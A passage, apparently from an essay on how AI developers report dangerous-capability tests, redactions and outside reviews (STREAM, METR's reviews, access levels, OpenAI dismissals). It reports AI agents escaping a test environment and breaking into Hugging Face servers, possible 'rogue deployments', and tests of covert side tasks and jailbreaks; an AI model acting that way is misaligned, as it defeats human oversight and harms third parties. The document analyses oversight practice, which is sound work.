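| Threat relevance | The threat model, the results that would confirm or rule out the danger, and an example item with a response | A visitor who wants the prize; more than one leak in 100 conversations is a failure; one message and its reply |
| Construction, grading and scoring | The number of items, how they are scored, who graded them and how often graders agreed | 40 conversations; two graders, who agreed on 39 |
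| Elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards that were on, and how testers brought out the model's abilities | Version 3.2 with its standing instructions; one tester, five hours |
| Model performance | Typical or best results, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 29; none of 40 on version 3.3 |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another comparison and the reason for using it | No human baseline, because the staff know the answer; version 3.3 is the comparison |
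| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions, the time allowed for reading the results before release, and any disagreements | Low risk; one grader thought it was moderate |

Outsiders can also use STREAM to score a report, so it matters how fully a developer answers its questions. "Two experts graded the replies" is a minimal answer to the question about graders. A fuller answer would add the experts' qualifications, how they worked and how often they disagreed, which would show whether another pair might have reached a different result.

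The questions about interpretation are less familiar and probably harder for developers to answer. Readers would want to know if a team had two days to read its results before the release date, or if one of its experts thought the model was more dangerous than one would conclude from the card. Developers could publish either fact without helping anyone make a weapon.

STREAM allows developers to withhold hazardous details from the public report. They should then give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the card. McCaslin and colleagues flag the questions most likely to raise such hazards, but a developer may use the same procedure for any other detail if it reasonably believes publication would be against the public interest. The developer still decides what is hazardous, but the third party sees the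 details it withholds.

Four of the eight authors work at METR or SecureBio, which both test models for developers and could be paid to supply such statements. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could check a withheld detail without being given access to it.

STREAM covers how well developers report a test, not how good the test was, so a developer could score well by answering all the questions about a badly designed test. The first version also concentrates on benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues note that many of their considerations overlap with red teaming. In red teaming, the number of items may mean very little, and a reader needs to know the hours spent and the kinds of attack tried.

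For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the score can't be compared with scores on the original test, so readers need to know exactly what changed. Developers can also test a model only with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak.

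*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports published that spring, so any gaps in them are likely to be at least as common in other reports.

### Missing settings and unreported tests

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal, sets out a common record for reporting results from any kind of AI testing. It is based on a review of 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems and on interviews with people who run or use evaluations. Its public tool fills in the record from existing sources and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 100,000 results. No field is compulsory, because the researchers expected that another long form would go unused. The tool flags missing settings, shows how complete the documentation is, and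 separates developers' own results from those of outsiders.

In the collection, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers gave none. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases. Different settings could explain many of the differences, but readers can't check this unless someone publishes the settings.

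The tool can flag a missing setting in a published result, but a test the developer never mentioned is much harder to notice. Reuel and colleagues complain that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which leaves gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". Their wider framework includes preregistration, in which evaluators publicly record what they plan to test before they begin. The tool collects only items likely to appear in published documents and leaves preregistration to separate registries.

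Registration could be very simple for red teaming. If a developer registered twelve exercises and its system card described nine, readers would know to ask about the other three. The developer would need to name only broad areas, such as virology or fraud, so the list would reveal little. Having to explain exercises it cancelled for innocent reasons would be a small nuisance.

### Biology results for Claude and GPT

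Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the description of the main biology exercise from Anthropic's system card. Participants used Mythos on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The table shows these passages alongside SecureBio's summary of its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

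| Checklist | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mythos 5.2, the configuration with fewer restrictions | Several variants of one model, with different safeguards on |
| Attempts | 16 participants in each scenario | At least ten runs of the virology test |
| Time and skill | A 16-hour task; a team of phage experts wrote the top report | 18 days from first access to final report; virologists also questioned the model by hand |
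| Example item | The topics of the two scenarios | A description of what each test measures |
| Grading | A composite score, with feasibility marked out of 10 | Share of correct answers, leaving out refused questions |
| Baseline | Opus 5.5, and participants' views on working without the model | Human experts at 21.6 percent, and earlier models |
| Main result | No report scored above 3 for feasibility | About 61 percent on the virology test |

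The two main results aren't comparable, because one measures what people achieved with a model's help and the other measures how well a model answers difficult questions. A model could answer such questions very well and still be bad at helping people with a long project. Anthropic's card describes Mythos somewhat like this, as good at reviewing literature but prone to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

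Anthropic reported that 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos. From these counts, a reader can calculate a 95 percent interval of about 57 to 93 percent for similar participants. But these are participants' opinions, and people are often bad at guessing how they would have managed without a tool they have just used. Giving the task to a second group without the model would provide a measurement instead.

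The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed its second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, the estimate doesn't show how close Mythos is to the threshold. A cutoff of 20 working days would mean that Mythos is close and the next model may cross it, while a cutoff of 100 would leave plenty of room.

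SecureBio's 61 percent also depends on how refusals are counted. It is a "refusal-corrected" score, which leaves out any question the model refused. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the others right, its corrected score is 60 percent, although a user would have received only 30 correct answers. The corrected score is the better measure of the model's knowledge, and therefore of what someone could get from it after defeating the safeguards. SecureBio states that the score doesn't describe the help available to ordinary users. Readers could easily misunderstand the number if a developer copied it into its system card without that caveat.

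OpenAI's card gives the result of the company's own assessment as a risk level, which was High for biological and chemical capabilities according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests behind the High level, the tests for the more serious Critical level and "additional informational assessments". This separation is useful because it shows readers which tests informed the rating and makes it harder for a developer to count a test only when its result is reassuring. The card also has a change log, which shows readers what OpenAI altered after publication, provided that the company logs every change.

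The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running the final rounds of tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version rather than an early snapshot. It also notes that neither Anthropic nor outsiders had tested the model for chemical risks. A reader who sees a long chapter on weapons could easily assume that it covers chemical risks, and one sentence saying that it doesn't would prevent the mistake without putting anyone at risk.

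### Results of attacks on the safeguards

Developers give fewer numbers when they summarize attacks on their safeguards. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. That description would fit a drop in the attack success rate from 40 percent to 20 percent or from 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent. For a safeguard against biological weapons, whether the rate is near the higher or lower pair of figures matters far more than whether it halved.

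The older model may be a low baseline, at least in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. It answered 99 percent of the harmless prompts correctly, so it wasn't overly cautious. The 66 percent doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about the newer model, because refusing a plain request is different from resisting a jailbreak. But it gives readers some idea of the baseline, which the word "significantly" doesn't convey.

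OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated red teaming took more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU. OpenAI clearly spent a lot of money on the search, but readers can't work out how many attacks it ran from GPU hours alone. There were about 42 million if the average attack took one GPU minute, but about 700,000 if it took a GPU hour. The numbers of attempts and successes, with a list of broad attack types, would be more useful.

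For Claude, the clearest published statement is in the September card for the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The value of this statement depends on whether Anthropic defined "critical" before testing began and on how hard people looked for one.

SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra is more informative than any of these, even in summary. A test needs at least 47 requests to produce a figure of 2.1 percent, rounded to one decimal place. If the repaired variant faced at least 47 independent requests and refused them all, a reader can be fairly confident that it would accept fewer than about 6 percent of similar ones. SecureBio's full technical report contains its results, methods and limitations, so readers needn't rely on such inferences.

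A refusal rate can still hide differences in severity. In some cases where the early variant didn't refuse, it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky than full cooperation but warned that the help might carry over to dangerous inputs. It also explained that gaps in the model's refusals matter even when the classifiers block everything, because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and developers switch them off for some trusted users.

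### Outside testers in the card

Google's cards are harder to compare against the same checklist. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a model since succeeded by Gemini 4, is separate from the model card, so a reader has to find and compare two documents. The report covers four areas of severe risk, one of which combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. An overall judgment on that area could hide a weakness in biology behind reassuring results in the other three fields, unless the report also gives results for each field.

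A critic writing on Mowshowitz's site objected that Google hadn't named the outside organizations that tested Gemini 3. If readers knew the names, they could judge the testers' experience and ask them whether Google had described their work fairly. The critic accepts that a careful outside report takes time, but thinks named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day. They could also say that nothing they found had seriously alarmed them, and publish their detailed concerns later.

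SecureBio's work for OpenAI comes fairly close to this. SecureBio published a summary in its own words on its own website 15 days after the model's release. It kept control of its methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities. It also compared its work with a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum. For the first two weeks, however, people using the model had only OpenAI's account of SecureBio's findings.

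According to Mowshowitz's outline, Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models includes sections on a report about the model's capabilities by METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, and on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These sections concern autonomy and alignment, so they don't provide an outside view of the bacteriophage exercise. The card for the 5.1 models disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risk, although its evidence on those risks depended heavily on the judgment of a few experts.

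Naming a respected tester can make a system card look more thoroughly checked than it was. A developer could write that outsiders "tested the model before release" when they had four days with an early version and never saw the developer's own results. Testers should therefore state what they had access to, for how long, and whether the developer could edit their statement. If the developer withheld hazardous material, testers should also state whether they read it and whether the card's conclusion still holds. Some outsiders, including METR, have started to review redactions this way.

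### Does hazard explain the gaps?

Developers promise to publish the important information but leave themselves room to withhold the rest. McCaslin and colleagues quote a commitment by Anthropic to release key information about how it evaluates and deploys its models, "not including sensitive details". OpenAI's equivalent commitment covers the scope of testing, its capability evaluations, its reasoning, and any other context "decisive in the decision to deploy". The word "sensitive" could cover a recipe for a toxin, a trade secret or an awkward result, and OpenAI decides what was decisive.

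The next table sorts the items readers most often lack. The pattern is fairly clear, though a developer might reasonably disagree about a particular case.

| Item | Hazardous? | Commercially sensitive? | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a working jailbreak | Yes | Sometimes, if it reveals how a safeguard works | The type of attack, the counts and the retest |
| Biology questions and the model's replies | Often | Rarely, though publication can spoil the test | A harmless example of similar difficulty |
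| Detailed grading rules | Often | Rarely | The graders' expertise and how often they agreed |
| Techniques for bringing out abilities | Sometimes | Often | The general approach and the computing budget |
| Exact version and safeguards | Rarely | Sometimes | A version label and a list of which layers were on |
| Attempts and successes | No | No | The numbers |
| Testers' hours and skill | No | Rarely | Total hours and broad qualifications |
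| Human baseline | No | No | The score and a description of the people |
| Result that would have crossed the threshold | Rarely | No | The result, or examples of it |
| Outside tester's name and statement | No | Only if a contract forbids it | Both |

The risk of misuse explains the first three rows well and the next two partly, but it doesn't explain the other five. Similarly, perhaps five of the 28 questions in STREAM's checklist ask for something that could help a misuser: the threat model, the example item, the grading criteria, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques. Even for those, a developer can usually give a less specific answer that keeps some of the evidence.

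Reuel and colleagues also found that developers left out settings such as temperature when reporting ordinary mathematics and programming tests, where disclosing them could do no harm. The outsiders in the paired reports omitted most of these settings too. Much of what is missing from system cards is therefore probably missing out of habit or because nobody had time to collect it, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that developers are hiding something bad.

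Developers have better reasons for some of the harmless omissions than they usually give. A card published on launch day may have to describe a model that changed shortly before, as GPT-6.2 Astra did eleven days before its launch, and a number from the old variant could mislead people about the new one. A card may also omit a threshold because no numerical threshold exists. Anthropic's experts weigh many kinds of evidence about biology, and if the company set the limit at 20 working days, it might have to ignore other signs that a model at 18 days was dangerous or that a model at 22 days was not.

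Critics can accept most of the reasons for withholding results and still ask for more disclosure. An old result is safe to publish if the card says which model variant it came from, and a finding that led to a fix is some of the best evidence that the testing worked. For thresholds, STREAM asks only that a card state which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability, and what would prove the conclusion wrong. Anthropic could do this with two or three examples, such as a team without phage experts producing a plan that graders rated 7 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz describes the present method as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe". He thinks it usually leads to good decisions, but doubts that it will give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

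Developers could address the remaining doubt with little effort by marking each omission and giving the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is separate from its system cards, has a section headed "Redaction scope and transparency", so the company already treats redaction as something that needs explaining. A system card could do the same with a short note at each gap, such as "attack text withheld because it still works on other models" or "hours not recorded". Without such notes, omissions are easy to miss, even for people who read every card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says he skips the many passages that have to be there but look exactly as expected. A familiar passage with one number missing looks much the same as before.

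## Outside reviewers who see the unredacted report

Even when a developer marks and explains each cut in a system card, readers have to take the explanation on trust. An outside reviewer can reduce this reliance on trust by comparing the full report with the version the developer plans to publish, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer then tells the public whether the cuts matter, without revealing the removed material.

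Suppose the museum asks a security researcher to compare its full report on the quiz assistant with the version on its website. The researcher might write that the museum removed the attack messages and the transcripts, and that nothing in them makes the flaw look worse. If the museum had also deleted a sentence saying that its tester had read the assistant's instructions beforehand, someone who had seen only the website couldn't have noticed, but the researcher could object that readers would misunderstand the 6 successes in 40.

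A reviewer who only compares the redacted report with the full one can't tell whether the full one is true. If the museum had invented the 40 conversations, both versions would contain the same invention. To catch that, the reviewer would need to see the logs, question the staff or test the assistant.

### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic tried this kind of review in 2025 with a report on sabotage, the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the four tests that Anthropic asked it to apply to the redactions:

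- scope: what kinds of information Anthropic removed, and how much
- justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- balance: whether Anthropic's legitimate reasons for secrecy outweigh what the public would gain from seeing the material
- materiality: whether any redaction bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report

A redaction can have a good reason behind it and still hide material information. The researchers who withheld the type H toxin sequence had a plausible safety reason, but the sequence was highly material. If the museum blacked out the price of the mug, it would have no good reason to, but nobody would be misled about the flaw.

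The materiality test covers only redactions that affect the reviewer's disagreements. If a hidden passage is the main reason the reviewer agrees with a claim, the redaction passes the test as worded, even though readers have lost their best reason to believe the claim. In practice, METR applied the test more broadly and asked whether a redaction affected its assessment at all. It needed this broader test because the most important redactions in Anthropic's report hid evidence that supported Anthropic's case.

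### The one group of cuts that mattered

Anthropic's redactions were fairly small. They covered how the company filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

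Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that each redaction served one of these purposes and found the overall balance reasonable. But it didn't report how much was removed for each purpose, and the only downside of disclosure it mentioned was the benefit to competitors. Anthropic therefore probably removed more to protect commercially sensitive information than to prevent misuse.

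The material redactions concerned how much more capable each model was than the one before. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, nor Opus 4.1 than Opus 4. METR thought the redacted evidence for this was especially important and recommended that Anthropic summarize it. In the final public version, Anthropic discloses that it gave METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4, and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance if nobody had improved the algorithms. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the details and the estimate themselves.

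Readers can learn from the summary what kind of evidence exists, but not whether the increase was twofold or tenfold. METR saw the estimate and some of the method behind it, but couldn't directly verify it. METR also relied on redacted information when it agreed that Anthropic's conclusion applied to Opus 4.1. On this point, readers are trusting a figure that Anthropic calculated and METR found believable. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR could have objected to an implausible figure, but it falls well short of independent verification.

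METR probably learned more by asking questions than by comparing the two versions. It gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm or explain. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to bring out nearly the best performance Anthropic had seen. The answers are still private, but METR disclosed that one had been doubtful. Anthropic first described a certain kind of training pressure as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Comparing the versions would not have revealed this problem, because Anthropic believed its original answer.

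METR also wanted to ask the same questions of employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them, and other employees, privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good and would take little effort to repeat with more people.

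### Five footnotes and some private answers

In March 2026 METR finished reviewing a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted five passages and gave a reason for each in a footnote, so METR could compare each reason with the text it covered.

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR accepted these labels overall but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. The fifth label was "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". These corrections are small, but the public has only the label to judge what was removed. Someone who reads "public safety" may imagine instructions for a weapon, when the passage might partly concern how the company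 protects itself.

METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it also thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little harm. It didn't say which one, so readers don't know which redaction to challenge. Reviewers could avoid this by numbering the redactions and giving a verdict on each, which would reveal nothing about their contents.

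METR also asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points. Because of the private answers, it dropped two of its objections and downgraded a third from significant to minor. One of the dropped objections concerned Anthropic's statement that the new model refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR asked why, and Anthropic explained privately. The published review records that the explanation was good enough but doesn't include it, so readers with the same question can't see the answer.

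The downgraded objection is easier to judge because METR published some of the facts. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking, but the scan failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of Anthropic's published tests had methodological problems. The test measured how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and Anthropic said the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected mistakes. People who read only Anthropic's report would have had no reason to doubt the score.

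METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have included these private answers in its report. The four tests leave this gap because they cover only passages that a developer wrote and then removed. A developer could pass all four by leaving awkward facts out of even the full version and mentioning them only if a reviewer asked.

Some of the most useful objections required no private access. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card, five of them had originally called this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Anyone could have compared Anthropic's claim with the system card, but few people have time to.

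In a separate review, METR examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, and recommended that people read the review of the original. Otherwise the public might have seen only the improved argument and not known that the original was weak.

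### Four companies in one report

METR's next project was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report on all four. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

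The report opens with a redaction summary statement. In one sentence, METR assures readers that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can easily look for such a sentence in later reports and ask questions if it is missing or has new qualifications. But it doesn't show how many redactions there were or where they fell. METR explains that it noted a redaction only if it subjectively judged the information to be highly relevant. It left out "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its claims without mentioning them individually.

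The companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Anthropic, however, could have vetoed the entire March review. METR wants future agreements to limit a company's control to redactions.

But each of the four companies could also leave the project for any reason until it approved the release of any private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies with alarming results withdraw half the time and those with reassuring results withdraw 5 percent of the time. A public withdrawal would then multiply the odds that a company's results were alarming by ten. When withdrawals are secret, outsiders can't distinguish a company that withdrew from one that never joined, so they learn very little from a company's absence.

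The March arrangement included a veto, but it was better for the public in one respect, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked the review, people would have known it was missing and could have asked why. Companies that insist on a right to withdraw could similarly agree to have the reviewer announce at the start who is taking part.

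METR was both reviewer and author of an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. But the published evaluation omitted some details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, who works at METR, listed these cuts in an online comment and said that none had affected the conclusions or tone. METR was therefore vouching for cuts to its own work, rather than judging somebody else's redactions as it did with Anthropic's reports, and no second outsider compared the two versions.

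The terms of outside review have not improved steadily either. In June 2026, a month after the report on the four companies, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

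| Review | Whose text contained the cuts? | The company's control over the review | What readers learned about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The reviewer's | OpenAI reviewed it before publication | Three kinds of omitted material, none affecting the conclusions |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic's | Anthropic reviewed it and changed nothing | Each location, two general reasons, and the one material group |
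| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic's, plus one reworded point in the review | Anthropic could veto it | Each location and reason, with corrections to two labels |
| Four companies, May 2026 | The reviewer's | No approval right, but control over private facts and a silent exit | One general statement, with exceptions noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The reviewer's | OpenAI had to approve it | That the company's review changed no conclusions |

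### How much access is enough?

An outside evaluation of a model could mean a few days of asking it questions or months of studying its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels so that evaluators can state which they had. Each level combines access to the model, private information about it, and time.

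| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Working days | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator can question the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its reasoning | The developer's assertions about them | At least 20 | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and further training on the evaluator's own data | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 | A significant jump in ability |
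| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 | A very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They concede that the code is open to interpretation and that companies may be giving evaluators access that outsiders don't know about.

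Some evaluators have had less than even the lowest level's 20 working days. Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access. With so little time, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. A clean result from a short evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

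More access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak the details of a safeguard, or work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and on-site rooms for reading documents. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

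A reviewer checking redactions needs information more than access to the model. The reviewer can't tell whether a summary of red-team results is fair without the full reports and transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues include only at AL3, but doesn't need to examine the model's internal calculations. Companies can choose a different level for each kind of access, so a developer could show a reviewer all its transcripts while allowing only ordinary questions to the model. That would be a sensible minimum for any review of redactions.

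The access levels don't cover what evaluators may publish. An evaluator with AL3 access and a strict confidentiality agreement could know nearly everything about a model yet be unable to warn anyone. A statement of access should therefore also describe the company's rights over the evaluator's text.

### Dependence on the company

METR protects developers' secrets with six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its output. Staff may not use private information to comment on a developer, and even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a possible slip. Developers would probably share much less without these rules. But the rules also prevent outsiders from asking follow-up questions about anything private, and they limit how many colleagues can check a reviewer's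 judgment. For the October 2025 review, METR began with a small team and later got permission to involve the rest of its core staff, so more colleagues could check the reviewers' judgment.

The risk of losing access threatens a reviewer's independence more than these rules do. METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the four-company project and smaller decisions within it. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

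These choices affect how much weight readers should give a reviewer's statement that the cuts don't matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer approves 95 percent of harmless sets of redactions and 20 percent of misleading ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that the redactions are harmless by 4.75. If fear of losing access makes the reviewer more lenient, so that it approves half of the misleading sets, the multiplier falls to 1.9. A reviewer's willingness to complain therefore matters as much as its skill.

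METR's record on this is fairly good. It published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and listed its own compromises with the companies, which reviewers who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have done. Its reviews are much better evidence than a developer's unsupported assurance, particularly about whether the marked redactions are material. They are weaker evidence about facts only the company can measure and about anything nobody thought to ask.

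The main objection, as one reader commented on the four-company report, is that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." An AI company can stop inviting a reviewer it dislikes unless a law requires an audit, whereas a European bank can't remove the official who oversees its penetration test. Companies are under some pressure to continue, since people would notice if METR's reviews suddenly stopped, but only when the public knows that a review was planned.

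### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can do so.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research did the work and published it in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact. About five weeks after publication, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang.

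OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

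Korbak did make that link. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

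The other two cases are different. Balesni had been discussing a safety commitment with people at other companies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

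Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the letter comes from the people it dismissed. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. Both accounts of Korbak's case could be accurate. It may have been his job to talk to METR, and OpenAI may still have concluded that he shared something its policies didn't allow.

Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell reviewers. Korbak and colleagues report that former coworkers are afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules would also make it easier for the company to show that someone had broken them. Without such rules, an employee who isn't sure whether a fact is confidential will probably keep quiet, and a reviewer may mistake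 the silence for a lack of problems.

The letter also expresses a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The program has protocols for discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI is therefore still working with METR, but the amount of access is in dispute. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the program far more limited than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it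 doesn't fulfil the promise, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

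## Committing to a finding now and revealing it later

METR can judge a developer's redactions only if the developer gives it access, and readers then have to trust METR. A developer can also publish a commitment, which requires no reviewer. A commitment is a short code tied to the exact text of a hidden document. If the developer later releases the document, anyone can use the code to check whether the wording has changed.

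### From a document to a hash

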